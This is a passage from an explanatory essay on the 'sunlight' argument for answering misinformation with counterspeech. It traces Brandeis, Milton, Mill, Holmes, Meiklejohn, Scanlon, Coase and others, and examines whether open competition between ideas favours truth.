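# Free speech as a remedy for large-scale misinformation, and its limits on platforms run by AI

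## What "sunlight is the best disinfectant" claims

"Sunlight is the best disinfectant" is an American saying about openness. In free speech debates, it stands for what can be called the sunlight argument, which holds that open discussion corrects falsehood well enough that suppression is rarely justified. On this view, the remedy for a false claim is an answer to it, which lawyers call counterspeech. Examples include a rebuttal in a newspaper, a fact-check, or a note attached to a post. The argument has shaped American free speech law for about a century, and the companies that built the large social media services adopted it as a reason to leave most posts alone.

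Both the saying and the legal doctrine go back to Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who campaigned against corrupt politicians and powerful banks before he sat on the US Supreme Court from 1916 to 1939. He made the two claims fourteen years apart, about different problems.

### The bankers' fees

The sunlight line comes from "What Publicity Can Do", a December 1913 magazine article by Brandeis that he reprinted in *Other People's Money*. "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," he wrote, adding that electric light was the most efficient policeman. The words "is said to be" suggest that he was repeating a commonplace. He had already written in an 1891 letter to his fiancée, quoted in Coyle's *Sunlight and Shadows* (2017), that daylight on men's actions would "purify them as the sun disinfects".

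In 1913, Brandeis proposed publicity as a remedy for the fees that investment banks took for selling shares and bonds. Investors ultimately paid these fees, mostly without knowing how large they were. By his account, the syndicate that promoted the Steel Trust took securities that yielded $62.5 million in cash for a few weeks' work. He wanted the law to make bankers state their commission in every circular and advertisement, rather than cap it, and he expected investors who saw an excessive commission to refuse to buy. As evidence he pointed to London that spring, where the public had bought only about 10 per cent of nine new issues, apparently out of resentment at the middlemen's cut. The fee would also help buyers judge a security's quality, since bankers earned more for selling weaker ones.

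Brandeis said the facts had to be "actually brought home to the investor", in large type. Filing them with a public official would achieve almost nothing, he argued, just as a food law would achieve little if manufacturers reported their ingredients to a government department but left them off the label. A British disclosure law had largely failed, partly for this reason and partly because investors could waive it.

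This remedy is disclosure, or publishing hidden facts about a powerful body so that others can judge it. Brandeis had seen disclosure fail. In 1903 he urged Boston voters to reject James Michael Curley, a politician convicted of conspiring to defraud the federal government, but Curley won re-election and later became mayor and then governor. According to Coyle, Brandeis responded by planning more publicity for the next year's elections.

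### *Whitney v. California*

The second claim came out of a criminal case. Charlotte Anita Whitney, a social worker from a wealthy Oakland family, joined the radicals who left the Socialist Party in 1919 to form the Communist Labor Party, and she helped set up its California branch. That same year California passed a Criminal Syndicalism Act. The Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry *Whitney v. California* explains that the act made it a felony even to help form or join a group that taught violent political change. Whitney had not called for violence. Blasi (2000) notes in *Brandeis and the First Amendment* that she proposed a resolution in favour of peaceful methods, lost the vote and stayed in the party. California still convicted her, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction in 1927. Time reported that a pardon from the governor saved her from a sentence of one to fourteen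 years in San Quentin prison.

Brandeis voted with the rest of the Court. He thought a procedural obstacle kept it from considering her free speech defence, and he saw evidence of a criminal conspiracy. But he wrote a separate opinion, joined by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, that attacked the majority's reasoning so thoroughly that it reads like a dissent. He had originally drafted it as one, for a different case. If there is time to expose "the falsehood and fallacies" through discussion, he wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." The best-known American defence of answering speech with speech therefore comes from an opinion that upheld the speaker's conviction. The Court overruled *Whitney* in 1969, and Brandeis's view has largely prevailed since.

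Brandeis had not always held this view. In 1919 he joined the Court in upholding wartime convictions for speeches and leaflets against the draft. In a 2016 article for the American Historical Association, Philippa Strum, who wrote a book on the *Whitney* case, quotes his later admission that he had "not then thought the issues of freedom of speech out".

The phrase "if there be time" sets a condition, though people who quote the passage often leave it off. Under Brandeis's test in *Whitney*, a danger justifies suppression only when it is so close that it may arrive "before there is opportunity for full discussion". It must also be serious, because he considered a ban on speech too severe a measure against a trivial harm. He wrote that "only an emergency can justify repression", and he called discussion "ordinarily adequate protection" against harmful doctrines, which leaves room for exceptions.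 He had made the same exception in a 1920 dissent, where he accepted that in some emergencies a government cannot wait for the "conquest of error by truth".

The test fits slow harms badly because it depends only on whether there is an opportunity for discussion, regardless of whether the discussion succeeds. A false claim that will get someone killed tonight can count as an emergency, but one that erodes trust in elections over ten years hardly can, because there is always time for another rebuttal, even if every earlier one has failed.

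### Two remedies under one slogan

Disclosure and counterspeech both give the public more information. Disclosure laws force a powerful body to reveal true facts that it would rather hide, and nobody has to refute anything. Counterspeech instead answers a claim that is already public, and it depends on people choosing to speak. Disclosure fails when the facts never reach the public, or when the public reads them and does not care, as with Curley. Counterspeech can fail even when the public is paying attention, because people hear two conflicting accounts and may believe the wrong one.

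American courts distinguish between the two. In *Democracy Harms and the First Amendment*, Pearlstein (2022) points out that the Supreme Court has let the government impose disclosure rules on election advertising, even though compelling speech infringes the First Amendment, the US Constitution's free speech guarantee, just as much as forbidding it.

Outside the courts, the distinction has faded. *For Bad Speech, Is Sunlight Really the Best Disinfectant?*, an essay published on a libertarian website, observes that people now quote the 1913 line as a reason to let white supremacists make their case, on the theory that exposure will discredit them. In *Light Disinfects*, Phillips describes how the phrase is used in journalism to argue for covering mass shootings and racist movements. Technology companies preferred the 1927 wording. Jason Goldman, a member of Twitter's founding team, recalled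 in an interview for a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that he and his colleagues had thought "more speech was better speech".

Treating disclosure and rebuttal as one remedy leads people to cite evidence for one in support of the other. Food labels may well change what people buy, but that is weak evidence that a rebuttal will persuade people to give up a conspiracy theory. The sunlight metaphor suits disclosure better. Exposure hinders wrongdoing that depends on secrecy, but a false claim on a front page is already public and may be gaining believers.

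### The five premises

The counterspeech claim depends on five premises.

1. Answer: someone answers the falsehood. A person who knows, or can find out, that the claim is wrong says so publicly.
2. Reach: the answer reaches those who saw the falsehood. An answer that only circulates among people who never believed the claim does not count.
3. Belief: those people judge the answer on its merits. They weigh the evidence for it, and do not simply go by who is speaking or whose side it helps.
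4. Time: all this happens before the harm.
5. Censor: no available censor would do better. The comparison is with the officials, companies or software that would actually do the removing, including their mistakes and their motives.

Discussion prevents the harm only if all of the first four hold. The fifth is a comparison, and it can hold even if one of the others fails. In *The Marketplace of Ideas at the Anocratic Fork*, Grosshanten (2026) lists four similar assumptions behind counterspeech: that it is reliably effective, that it is available, that truth will prevail, and that everyone can use it equally. He thinks American law is dangerously wrong to rely on them.

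To see how the premises work, suppose that on a Monday evening someone in a town's Facebook group writes that bread from a local bakery has given three families food poisoning. In fact the families had a stomach virus. The writer was honestly mistaken, but the post is still misinformation, which means false or misleading claims whether or not the speaker means to deceive. Deliberate deception is called disinformation. By Saturday, market day, 2,000 people have seen the post.

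The answer premise holds, because on Wednesday the baker replies with a clean inspection report. Reach is harder. Facebook is a platform, a service that hosts users' posts and distributes them to other users. It relies on ranking, the automated choice of which posts each user sees and in what order. The alarming post drew a long argument in the comments and the reply drew very little, so suppose the reply reaches only 1,200 of the 2,000. Of these, 900 find the report convincing, while the other 300 distrust it because it comes from the baker. Only 800 of the 900 read it before Saturday. The remaining 1,200 of the original 2,000 walk past the stall believing the bread is bad. The figures are made up, but losses do compound in this way, so an answer can do fairly well at each stage and still miss most of the people who needed it.

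Deleting the post might have worked better. Moderation means enforcing a platform's rules by removing, hiding, demoting or labelling posts, and in a town group a volunteer administrator may do much of it. If the administrator had deleted the rumour within an hour, perhaps 300 people would have seen it. They would have had no public answer to read, but 300 is far fewer than 1,200. On Monday night, though, she had no way to know that the post was false. A policy of deleting unproven reports of food poisoning would have protected this baker, but in some other week it would have hidden a true warning. Whether the censor premise holds in this town depends on how often each outcome occurs, how bad each is, and whether the administrator has a grudge against the baker.

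She could also have labelled the post instead of deleting it. A platform that leaves a false post up with a correction underneath is answering it, which Just Security's *Statement for the Record* (2023) calls "classic 'counterspeech'". It adds that platforms, as private companies, have a constitutional right to label or remove posts as they see fit. A company that deletes a post therefore doesn't violate the First Amendment, but it does silence the speaker, so the argument about whether an answer would have been better applies to companies as much as to governments.

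If the post had sent an angry crowd to the bakery that same night, Wednesday's inspection report would have come too late to help, and Brandeis's exception for emergencies would become relevant. Even ordinary rumours leave little time for correction online. Greene (2022) remarks in *Government Counterspeech* that half a day is a very long time for a lie on the internet.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text. It can write, answer questions and classify posts. One LLM could have written the rumour, another drafted the baker's reply, and a third decided whether the post broke the rules.

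Civilisation-scale information harm is damage to a whole society's safety, or to its ability to learn what is true and act on it, caused by the spread or suppression of information. Examples include millions of people relying on a useless cure in a pandemic, and a government concealing the first weeks of an outbreak, a harm that more speech might have prevented. Pearlstein's "democracy harms" overlap with this category. They include damage to elections, to the working of courts and legislatures, and to the public's access to the information it needs to govern itself. She reports that in 2022 more than two-thirds of Republicans, compared with 3 per cent of Democrats, believed that Joe Biden owed his election to voter fraud. Officials, judges and journalists had been answering that claim for nearly two years, so a lack of answers does not explain why so many people still believed it.

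### "Truth wins" and "suppression does worse"

"Sunlight is the best disinfectant" can mean that people will eventually believe the truth if everyone may speak, an idea usually traced to John Stuart Mill and Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. It can also mean, more weakly, that discussion often fails but suppression does worse.

The strong claim predicts that open debate will eventually lead people to reject falsehoods. A falsehood that remains widely believed for decades despite good rebuttals is evidence against it. Even if the prediction is right, it sets no deadline, so people could reject every falsehood too late to prevent the harm.

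The weaker claim is the censor premise alone, and it is much harder to refute. A critic has to show that some actual censor would remove enough falsehood, and little enough truth, to leave people better off after counting the side effects. Evidence that people believe false things doesn't show this. Brandeis thought the side effects were large. In Strum's summary of his view, repressed speech goes underground, where nobody can challenge it. Blasi stresses Brandeis's more political worry that fear leads to repression and repression to hatred, which threatens stable government.

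Greene accepts much of the weaker claim but not the strong one. He calls Holmes's faith in the competition of ideas absurd, but argues that counterspeech avoids many of the problems of regulation, because misinformation is hard to define and people are rightly uneasy about letting social media executives or overworked moderators define it for them. Counterspeech leaves that judgement with the audience. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* is more optimistic and calls free expression "the most powerful tool to discover truth". It also maintains that misinformation is a small share of online content and is concentrated among people already disposed to believe it. If those readers had already made up their minds, neither removing the posts nor rebutting them would change much.

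The libertarian essay on bad speech abandons the strong claim. It predicts that free speech may increasingly hinder the pursuit of truth, but still defends it on the grounds of individual rights. Experiments on whether corrections work could not support or refute this defense, because it doesn't depend on their effectiveness.

The technology companies' version went further than any of these. The Knight essay lists among their stock phrases the idea that censorship is a cure "always worse than the disease". Brandeis did not believe that, since he accepted that censorship could be the better choice in an emergency.

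## The classic reasons for answering speech with speech

Brandeis summarized arguments that other writers had been developing since the 1640s. Those arguments fail under different conditions, so evidence against one often does not weaken another.

### Milton and the open encounter

In 1643 the English Parliament banned the printing of any book without an official licenser's approval. The poet John Milton replied the next year with a pamphlet, *Areopagitica*, in which he asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?"

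Milton's confidence was religious: he thought truth was strong "next to the Almighty" and needed no licensing to win. A reader who doesn't share his theology has only his rhetorical question to go on. Unless someone defines "free and open" beforehand, no result could prove him wrong, because a defender can explain any defeat of truth by saying that the encounter was not free enough.

Milton's practical arguments, which don't require truth to win, hold up better. He pointed out that licensers would need "infallibility and uncorruptedness" to do their job well. He expected them to ban truth more readily than anything else, because people used to the old view find a new truth less plausible than many familiar errors. Licensing also didn't work. A paper attacking Parliament was coming out every week despite the order, and he compared the licensers to a man who shuts his park gate to keep the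 crows in.

Milton also did not want everyone to take part in the encounter. He refused to tolerate "popery, and open superstition" because he believed Catholicism would destroy every other religion and civil authority if it could, and he thought no law could permit what was absolutely impious or evil. He wanted Parliament to tolerate only "neighbouring" differences. He did not object to punishment after publication. He approved of an earlier order that made printers register their names, which is a disclosure rule, and he recommended "the fire and the executioner" for anonymous books that turned out to be libellous. According to the free speech organisation FIRE, by 1649 his government work included censoring books before publication. Cambridge University Library describes the freedoms he sought as "partial and restricted".

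Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century critic, made the best objection to punishing authors only after publication. In his life of Milton, he compared it to sleeping with the doors unbolted because the law can hang a thief. The objection counts against the time premise, since the punishment comes after the damage. A reply can be drawn from *Areopagitica*: censorship before publication also keeps out truth, and a nation may wait ages to recover a truth it has rejected. But that reply implies that truth is much weaker than the famous line suggests.

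### Mill on the fallible censor

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) describes the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution as one of "those pleasant falsehoods which men repeat after one another", although readers often credit him with believing that truth always wins. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought Rome could have wiped out Christianity if its persecutions had been longer and more regular. The only advantage he granted truth was that people tend to keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery happens to fall in a tolerant period, which can take centuries.

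Mill added that severe enough penalties will generally stop the spread of both truth and error. This counts against the claim that suppression is futile, because it implies that a censor who targeted only falsehoods could succeed. Mill therefore needed reasons to oppose censorship even when it works.

1. The opinion that the censor wants to silence may be true.
2. The censor is sure that it is false, but censors are fallible, and whole ages have been sure of things that later ages found absurd.
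3. In silencing it, the censor decides the question for other people without letting them hear the other side.
4. Fallible people have good grounds for relying on a belief only while others are free to disprove it.
5. Silencing the opinion therefore destroys the grounds for the censor's own confidence.

Mill himself raised the objection that if governments may levy taxes and fight wars on judgements that could be wrong, they may also ban opinions they have carefully judged to be false and dangerous. He answered that presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation.

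Suppose a health ministry bans all criticism of a new vaccine. Before the ban, hostile researchers had looked for serious side effects and found none, which was good evidence of safety. After the ban, an absence of complaints is no longer evidence of safety, even for the ministry. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in an extract on The Victorian Web, observes that Mill has moved here from the benefits of holding true beliefs to the rationality of holding them. The argument therefore holds even if truth loses on a given occasion, as long as people eventually correct their errors. Mill thought that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument", but he didn't say how long this takes.

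The reply is strongest against a total ban. If one website deletes a rumour about a vaccine while researchers remain free to dispute the vaccine's safety in journals, most of the testing that Mill cared about continues. He would probably have answered that the website's readers then take the vaccine's safety on trust, which he thought was a poor way to hold a belief. That is a real harm, but a smaller one than losing the evidence altogether.

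Some censors say they are judging an opinion's harm, not its truth, as a platform does when it removes only "harmful" misinformation. Mill thought such censors still assumed they were infallible, but about an opinion's usefulness, which is as disputable as its truth and partly depends on it. But he did not protect speech in every setting. In the book's next chapter, he allows the press to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but lets the law punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Riley (2005), in *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression*, reads him as recommending a broad laissez-faire policy for speech, with exceptions where it severely damages others.

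### Half-truths and dead dogma

Mill thought that in most disputes each side has part of the truth, and the unpopular side has the part that everyone else is neglecting. His example was Rousseau. Mill considered Rousseau's attacks on civilisation further from the truth than the complacent opinions of the eighteenth century, but Rousseau saw how artificial society could demoralise people when hardly anyone else did.

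This argument is persuasive about politics and morals, but less so about a post that gives the wrong date for an election, which contains no neglected truth. Mill's defenders can reply that it is hard to tell in advance which false posts contain some truth. The rumour about the bakery was wrong about the bread, but three families were ill, and deleting the post would also have hidden the first sign of a stomach virus.

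Mill argued that even when the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They forget the reasons for it and, in time, what it means. They are also easy to mislead, because beliefs without grounds tend to give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument". On this view, someone who accepts vaccination only because everybody does is badly prepared for the first clever video against it. Mill insisted that people should hear the opposing case from those who believe it and will argue it as hard as they can, not just from a teacher's summary.

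A natural objection is that tolerating falsehoods to keep people alert does too much harm. A society should not need people to sell fake cancer cures so that everyone else remembers why chemotherapy works. Mill conceded much of this. He exempted mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, and he wrote that human well-being could almost be measured by the number of important truths that nobody disputes any longer. For those truths, he wanted teachers to invent a substitute for real opponents, as Socrates had done. If a classroom exercise can keep people alert, Mill's argument gives little protection to falsehoods in circulation, and even less to liars, who do not believe what they say. Mill answered the point about liars by arguing that people misstate facts in good faith so often that the law can rarely tell who is lying.

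Mill was also less optimistic about debate than his reputation suggests. He admitted that free discussion often entrenches committed partisans, who reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. The benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". This narrows the belief premise considerably. A rebuttal can fail with everyone who shared the falsehood and still be worthwhile if enough undecided people are listening.

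### Holmes and the competition of the market

In 1918 a group of Russian immigrants in New York distributed leaflets that opposed the American intervention in Russia and called for a general strike. Courts convicted them under wartime speech laws and sentenced them to up to twenty years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), with Holmes and Brandeis dissenting. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Abrams v. United States* notes that Holmes, who wrote the dissent, dismissed the leaflets as the "silly" work of an "unknown man".

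Months earlier, Holmes had written the opinion upholding a conviction over circulars opposing the draft. Scholars still disagree about whether he changed his mind (*Internal and External Holmes*, 2008). Holmes said in the dissent he had never seen reason to doubt the earlier decisions.

In his dissent, Justice Holmes wrote that persecuting people for their opinions is "perfectly logical" if you are certain of your premises and have the power to sweep away opposition. But people who remember that "time has upset many fighting faiths" may come to believe that they will do better by "free trade in ideas", and that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". The National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States* gives this as the dissent's key passage. Lawyers later shortened it to "the marketplace of ideas".

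Holmes's test of truth, whether an idea wins acceptance in the market, is odd because whether a claim is true usually doesn't depend on whether people accept it. He may have meant that truth is whatever wins. In that case truth wins by definition, and a hoax that convinces everyone is true. He may instead have meant that winning is the best evidence of truth we can get. That is more sensible, but the strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the market has favoured true ideas over merely attractive ones. Mill instead asked whether a belief had survived free attempts to refute it. He gave popularity no weight, since popular opinion had condemned Socrates.

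The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn made the most forceful objection in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948). He granted that citizens have to reach their conclusions through public discussion, but he thought Holmes had given them an excuse to stop checking their own beliefs and leave that to the market. People would then argue only to win, and truth would become whatever a person or a nation "can get away with".

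A defender of Holmes can answer that he called competition the best test of truth, and the best test may still be a poor one. The obvious alternative is to let officials certify what is true, but Holmes's point that time has overturned many faiths counts at least as strongly against that. In the same passage he described the Constitution as an experiment that relies on "imperfect knowledge". On this reading, he was more a sceptic about certainty than a believer in the market. He still had to assume that open competition does better than chance, or he would have had no reason to favour free trade in ideas.

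Like Brandeis after him in *Whitney*, Holmes made an exception for emergencies. He would have allowed an immediate check on speech where it was needed to save the country. He could easily deny that the *Abrams* leaflets came near that standard, partly because an unknown man with a leaflet could reach so few people.

### What voters need to hear

Meiklejohn's own theory bases free speech on self-government more than on the discovery of truth. He argued that in a democracy the rulers and the ruled are the same people, so officials who decide which opinions are too dangerous for the public to hear are controlling the people who employ them. He was writing while the federal government was compiling lists of disloyal organisations, and he complained that the Attorney General had restricted what foreign visitors could say in public to protect American minds.

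Meiklejohn's model was the New England town meeting, where citizens gather to decide about roads and schools. A moderator restricts speech heavily. Nobody may interrupt, wander from the subject or abuse other people, and if twenty members of a party agree on an argument, only one needs to read it out. But the moderator may not rule a speaker out of order because the speaker's view seems false or dangerous. What matters, Meiklejohn wrote, is "not that everyone shall speak, but that everything worth saying shall be said".

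Meiklejohn's theory needs a stronger version of the reach premise than Mill's or Milton's does. A reply that the law allows is still no use to voters unless they see it before they vote. A service that let one faction post the same claim ten thousand times while the reply went unseen would fail Meiklejohn's standard, even if it censored no one.

His theory also protects less speech than its absolute language suggests. Meiklejohn limited the First Amendment's full protection to speech that bears on questions voters must decide, and left private and commercial speech with the ordinary protection that the law gives property. He suggested that the government might restrict some atomic and bacteriological research without violating the First Amendment. His theory therefore protects a false claim about vote counting much more than a false advertisement for a medicine. A claim that a vaccine kills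 people counts as both private and public speech under his theory, since it concerns a personal medical choice and a public policy.

Falsehood can itself damage self-government. Citizens who are wrong about who won the last election are badly placed to judge the next one, and hearing everything does not obviously help them. Meiklejohn replied that citizens who are competent to choose a government must be competent to hear bad ideas, and that to fear any idea is "to be unfit for self-government". This argument about authority explains why officials should not choose for voters, but it does not make the voters' choice wiser. Someone who cares mainly about good decisions may therefore find the harm from falsehood too great to accept.

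### The listener's own judgement

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon addressed Holmes's remark about persecution. His 1972 essay, reprinted in *The Difficulty of Tolerance* (2003), starts from the fact that free speech protects some acts even when they cause harms that would normally justify legal penalties. He admitted that this looks irrational from a certain point of view.

Scanlon's explanation limited the reasons a state may use to restrict speech. A state may not restrict speech because listeners will come to hold false beliefs. Nor may it do so because listeners will act harmfully, if the speech contributed only by persuading them that the act was worth doing. Scanlon called this the Millian Principle. He derived it from the idea that autonomous people see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe, and so could not accept a state that claimed the right to decide for them.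 The state may still punish threats and orders, or stop someone from handing out the means to do harm. Scanlon's example was an inventor who wants to publish an easy method of making nerve gas at home.

This argument protects misinformation more than the others do. It applies even when everyone knows that the claim is false, nobody has answered it, and the harm will be large. It doesn't depend on people coming to believe the truth, because it concerns what a state may do to its citizens, whatever they end up believing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* presents it as a constraint on legitimate state action, so a private company that deletes a post does not obviously violate it.

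Scanlon's principle protects too much. He later conceded that it was hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising, which almost everyone accepts. A lie also interferes with the listener's judgement, so respect for autonomy might favour banning it. Another problem, raised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is whether someone who advises bank robbers is less responsible for the robbery than the getaway driver. If not, the distinction between giving people reasons to act and giving them the means to act matters less morally than Scanlon needed it to.

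Scanlon later moved to a theory that weighs the various interests of speakers and audiences. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, he called his original theory "mistaken in important respects", though he still ranked autonomy theories above democratic ones. Other philosophers have not given up on the original theory. Godfrey-Smith (2026) uses the 1972 argument to support broad toleration of expression, while acknowledging that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. A supporter can fairly say that the state must decide which claims are lies before it can stop them, and that autonomous people wanted to keep that decision for themselves. This answer works well for disputed claims but badly for a fake polling date, where the state is not settling anything a reasonable person would want to think through.

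### Distrust of the censor

Justice Everywhere's *Intellectually Humble Free Speech Law* points out that viral misinformation challenges the appeals to truth, democracy and autonomy. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer had already objected in *Free Speech: A Philosophical Enquiry* (1982) that the appeal to truth assumes, without evidence, that reason prevails, and that it ranks the search for knowledge above other values without saying why. He found the argument from governmental incompetence most persuasive. Officials have a long record of error about what is true and what is dangerous, so we should be wary of letting any of them decide.

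The argument supports the weaker reading of the sunlight slogan, that suppression does worse than open debate, and it holds even if truth does not win. A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the censor's motives. Suppose officials review 1,000 alarming claims, of which 900 are false and 100 are true. If they judge nine in ten of each kind correctly, they remove 810 falsehoods and 10 true warnings. Removal is then worthwhile unless losing one true warning is worse than leaving up 81 falsehoods. Now suppose half the true warnings embarrass the government, and the officials remove all 50 of those and 5 of the others. They still remove 810 falsehoods, but they also remove 55 true warnings, or one for about every 15 falsehoods.

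The best objection to the argument from distrust is that it would count against other kinds of regulation too. Governments also make mistakes about medicines, bridges and bank accounts, but hardly anyone concludes that they should stop regulating them. One reply is that officials have an unusual interest in what gets suppressed, because much of the speech they might suppress is criticism of themselves. Another reply, from Mill's argument about testing beliefs, is that banning a true claim also silences the people who would have pointed out the mistake, whereas patients and journalists can still speak up when a regulator approves a dangerous drug.

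These replies make speech a special case without making every restriction equally suspect. A rule against false polling dates leaves officials little discretion, and anyone can check the answer, whereas a rule against "misleading claims about the economy" gives a government power over its critics. Distrust of government is a strong reason to oppose the economy rule but only a weak reason to oppose the polling rule. Because it distinguishes between restrictions in this way, it is the most useful of the classic reasons, but it cannot support an absolute rule against restricting speech.

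Distrust of the censor can also apply beyond government. *Should We Trust the Censor?* (Whittington, 2024) includes campus administrators and technology company employees among the people whom advocates of restriction trust too easily. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog hosted by Reason, describes the arguments from truth, democracy and autonomy as partly persuasive but treats distrust of the censor as decisive. A company cannot imprison anyone, and its users can leave, so its mistakes may matter less than a state's. But it may judge far more speech than any licenser in Milton's London, and its employees have their own reasons to favour some claims over others.

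The table compares each reason with the five premises. "Belief" here means that enough listeners judge the answer on its merits. For Mill, only the bystanders need to do so.

| Reason | Does truth need to win? | Premises it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Open encounter (Milton) | Yes | Answer, reach, belief |
| Fallible censor (Mill) | Only in the long run | Censor; answer, reach and belief over time |
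| Shared truth (Mill) | No, but people must combine the parts | Answer, reach, belief |
| Dead dogma (Mill) | No, it is already accepted | Answer, reach |
| Market competition (Holmes) | Yes, more often than not | Answer, reach, belief; time, because of his emergency exception |
| Self-government (Meiklejohn) | No | Answer, reach and belief, all in time for the vote |
| Listener autonomy (Scanlon, 1972 theory) | No | None of the five; it limits the state's reasons |
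| Distrust of government (Schauer) | No | Censor |

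## Whether open competition between ideas favours the truth

Holmes's test of truth assumes that open competition favours true ideas. Schauer, in *Facts and the First Amendment*, thinks the persistence of plainly false beliefs should embarrass defenders of free speech, who have repeated that assumption since Milton. Some defenders no longer rely on it. An essay from FIRE concedes that the flat Earth theory has survived overwhelming evidence against it, and instead defends free speech on the grounds that people who speak freely reveal what they believe, and that nobody can understand the world without knowing what people believe.

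Economists and lawyers have asked whether ideas behave like goods in a market. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have used models of people who learn from one another to work out more exactly when a crowd finds the truth.

### What a market in ideas rewards

The economist Ronald Coase noticed that most educated people wanted the government to regulate goods and leave ideas alone. They assumed that consumers choose badly and officials are competent when discussing goods, but assumed the reverse when discussing ideas. Coase (1974), in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, found no fundamental difference between the two markets and wanted economists to approach both the same way.

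Ronald Coase thought that, by economists' usual tests, the case for government intervention was stronger for ideas than for goods. He found it hard to believe that the public judges economic policy better than it judges food. The government polices false advertising, yet people would dismiss out of hand a "Federal Press Commission" to police false news. Ideas also have large effects on third parties. Writers do not compensate a country for the harm their proposals cause, nor can they collect the full value of the benefits.

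Coase blamed the double standard on the self-interest and self-esteem of intellectuals, who trade in ideas and want regulation only for other markets. As evidence, he cited American newspapers, which in 45 years had barely questioned federal control over their broadcasting rivals' programmes. British newspapers supported the BBC's monopoly because they feared that commercial stations would take their advertising, and the BBC at first could not broadcast news before 7 p.m.

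Coase argued that governments should regulate goods less if they are as incompetent as people think they are at regulating speech, or regulate ideas more if they are as capable as people think they are at regulating goods. He was not calling for censorship, and he accepted that the same considerations could carry different weight in different markets. That leaves room for the argument from distrust, so his paper weakens the market metaphor more than the case for free speech. *The Worst Test of Truth* makes a similar point from American law, where mail fraud and securities rules control information more strictly in markets than elsewhere, on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth.

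Coase also remarked that the public is usually more interested in the struggle between truth and falsehood than in the truth itself, so writers do better when a controversy continues. In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, Goldman and Cox (1996) examined the general thesis that people will hold more true beliefs in total if only market forces regulate speech. They rejected it, partly because they thought its supporters were confused about what competitive markets maximise. Under ideal conditions, competition gives consumers as much as possible of what they want, given what it costs to produce. Competing restaurants serve the food that customers like, whether or not it is healthy, and a perfectly efficient market will likewise supply flattering stories if readers prefer them to accurate ones.

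A defender can reply that people often do want the truth, especially when a mistake would cost them money. An investor will pay for accurate company accounts, and a weather forecaster who is usually wrong will lose customers. But buyers also have to be able to recognise the truth. Goldman and Cox point out that people who buy information don't know what it will be until they have it, and even then may be unable to tell whether it is true. They cite the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars stop selling and the quality on offer falls. Careful journalism has the same problem. A reporter who spends three days checking a story competes with one who makes a story up in an hour, and if readers can't tell the two apart, the checking costs money without bringing in any more.

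Competition sometimes forces honesty. If buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent, sellers with good products will disclose their quality, then those with fairly good products, and so on down. Goldman and Cox note that this works only where buyers can verify what a seller discloses and someone can punish lies. Company accounts roughly meet those conditions, but most political claims do not.

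Goldman and Cox also considered institutions that seek the truth by restricting speech. An American judge may keep relevant evidence from a jury if it is much more likely to mislead or prejudice the jurors than to inform them. A court is an easy case in some ways, because it has a trained judge and a single question to settle. Goldman and Cox also admit that most of their examples of helpful regulation are open to debate. But if the exclusion rule works as intended, more speech does not always bring listeners closer to the truth.

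### Unequal access

Even if listeners wanted the truth and could recognise it, they could only choose among the ideas that reached them. In *The Marketplace of Ideas*, Ingber (1984) argued that the classic theory suited a society of leaflets, small newspapers and town meetings, where speakers competed on fairly equal terms. By the mid-1950s, 94.3 per cent of American daily newspapers had no rival daily. Owners and managers decided which ideas the public would hear, and they had to please advertisers and a mass audience. Ingber expected all of these groups to prefer established views, which left little room for ideas that threatened existing power.

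He thought the law made this worse. The emergency exception lets officials stop speech when it is about to move people to act, so radical speakers are best protected when they have no audience. Grosshanten describes the complaint about access in terms of negative freedom, which is the absence of interference, and positive freedom, which is the capacity to make use of it. A person with no audience has negative freedom but little positive freedom.

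Ingber shows that competition between ideas favours the status quo, but this doesn't mean it favours falsehood, because established views are sometimes true. Gatekeepers who ignored outsiders kept out cranks as well as reformers. Ingber also wrote when reaching millions of people took a printing press or a broadcasting licence. Posting a message now costs almost nothing, although ranking systems still decide how many people see it. Cheap publishing has also helped the flat Earth theory, and if unequal access had been the main obstacle to truth, it should have helped truth more than it seems to have done.

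Ingber did not want the state to correct the market in ideas. He examined measures such as the Fairness Doctrine, which made American broadcasters air contrasting views on controversial issues, and rejected the reform proposals as unworkable and dangerous. A government that grants access to the media can favour its allies, so the censor premise has to cover regulators who add speech as well as those who remove it.

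### Condorcet's jury theorem

The most optimistic formal result is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, long before the market metaphor appeared. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and one person's being right doesn't change the probability that another is. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

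If 101 people each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, slightly better than a coin toss, the chance that a majority of them (at least 51) is right is about 84 per cent. With 1,001 people it is about 99.9 per cent. The chance rises with the size of the group because individual errors mostly cancel out, while the slight tendency towards the truth adds up.

By the same arithmetic, the majority will probably be wrong if a small, widespread bias makes each person slightly worse than chance. When each of the 101 is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 16 per cent of the time, and that figure approaches zero as the crowd grows.

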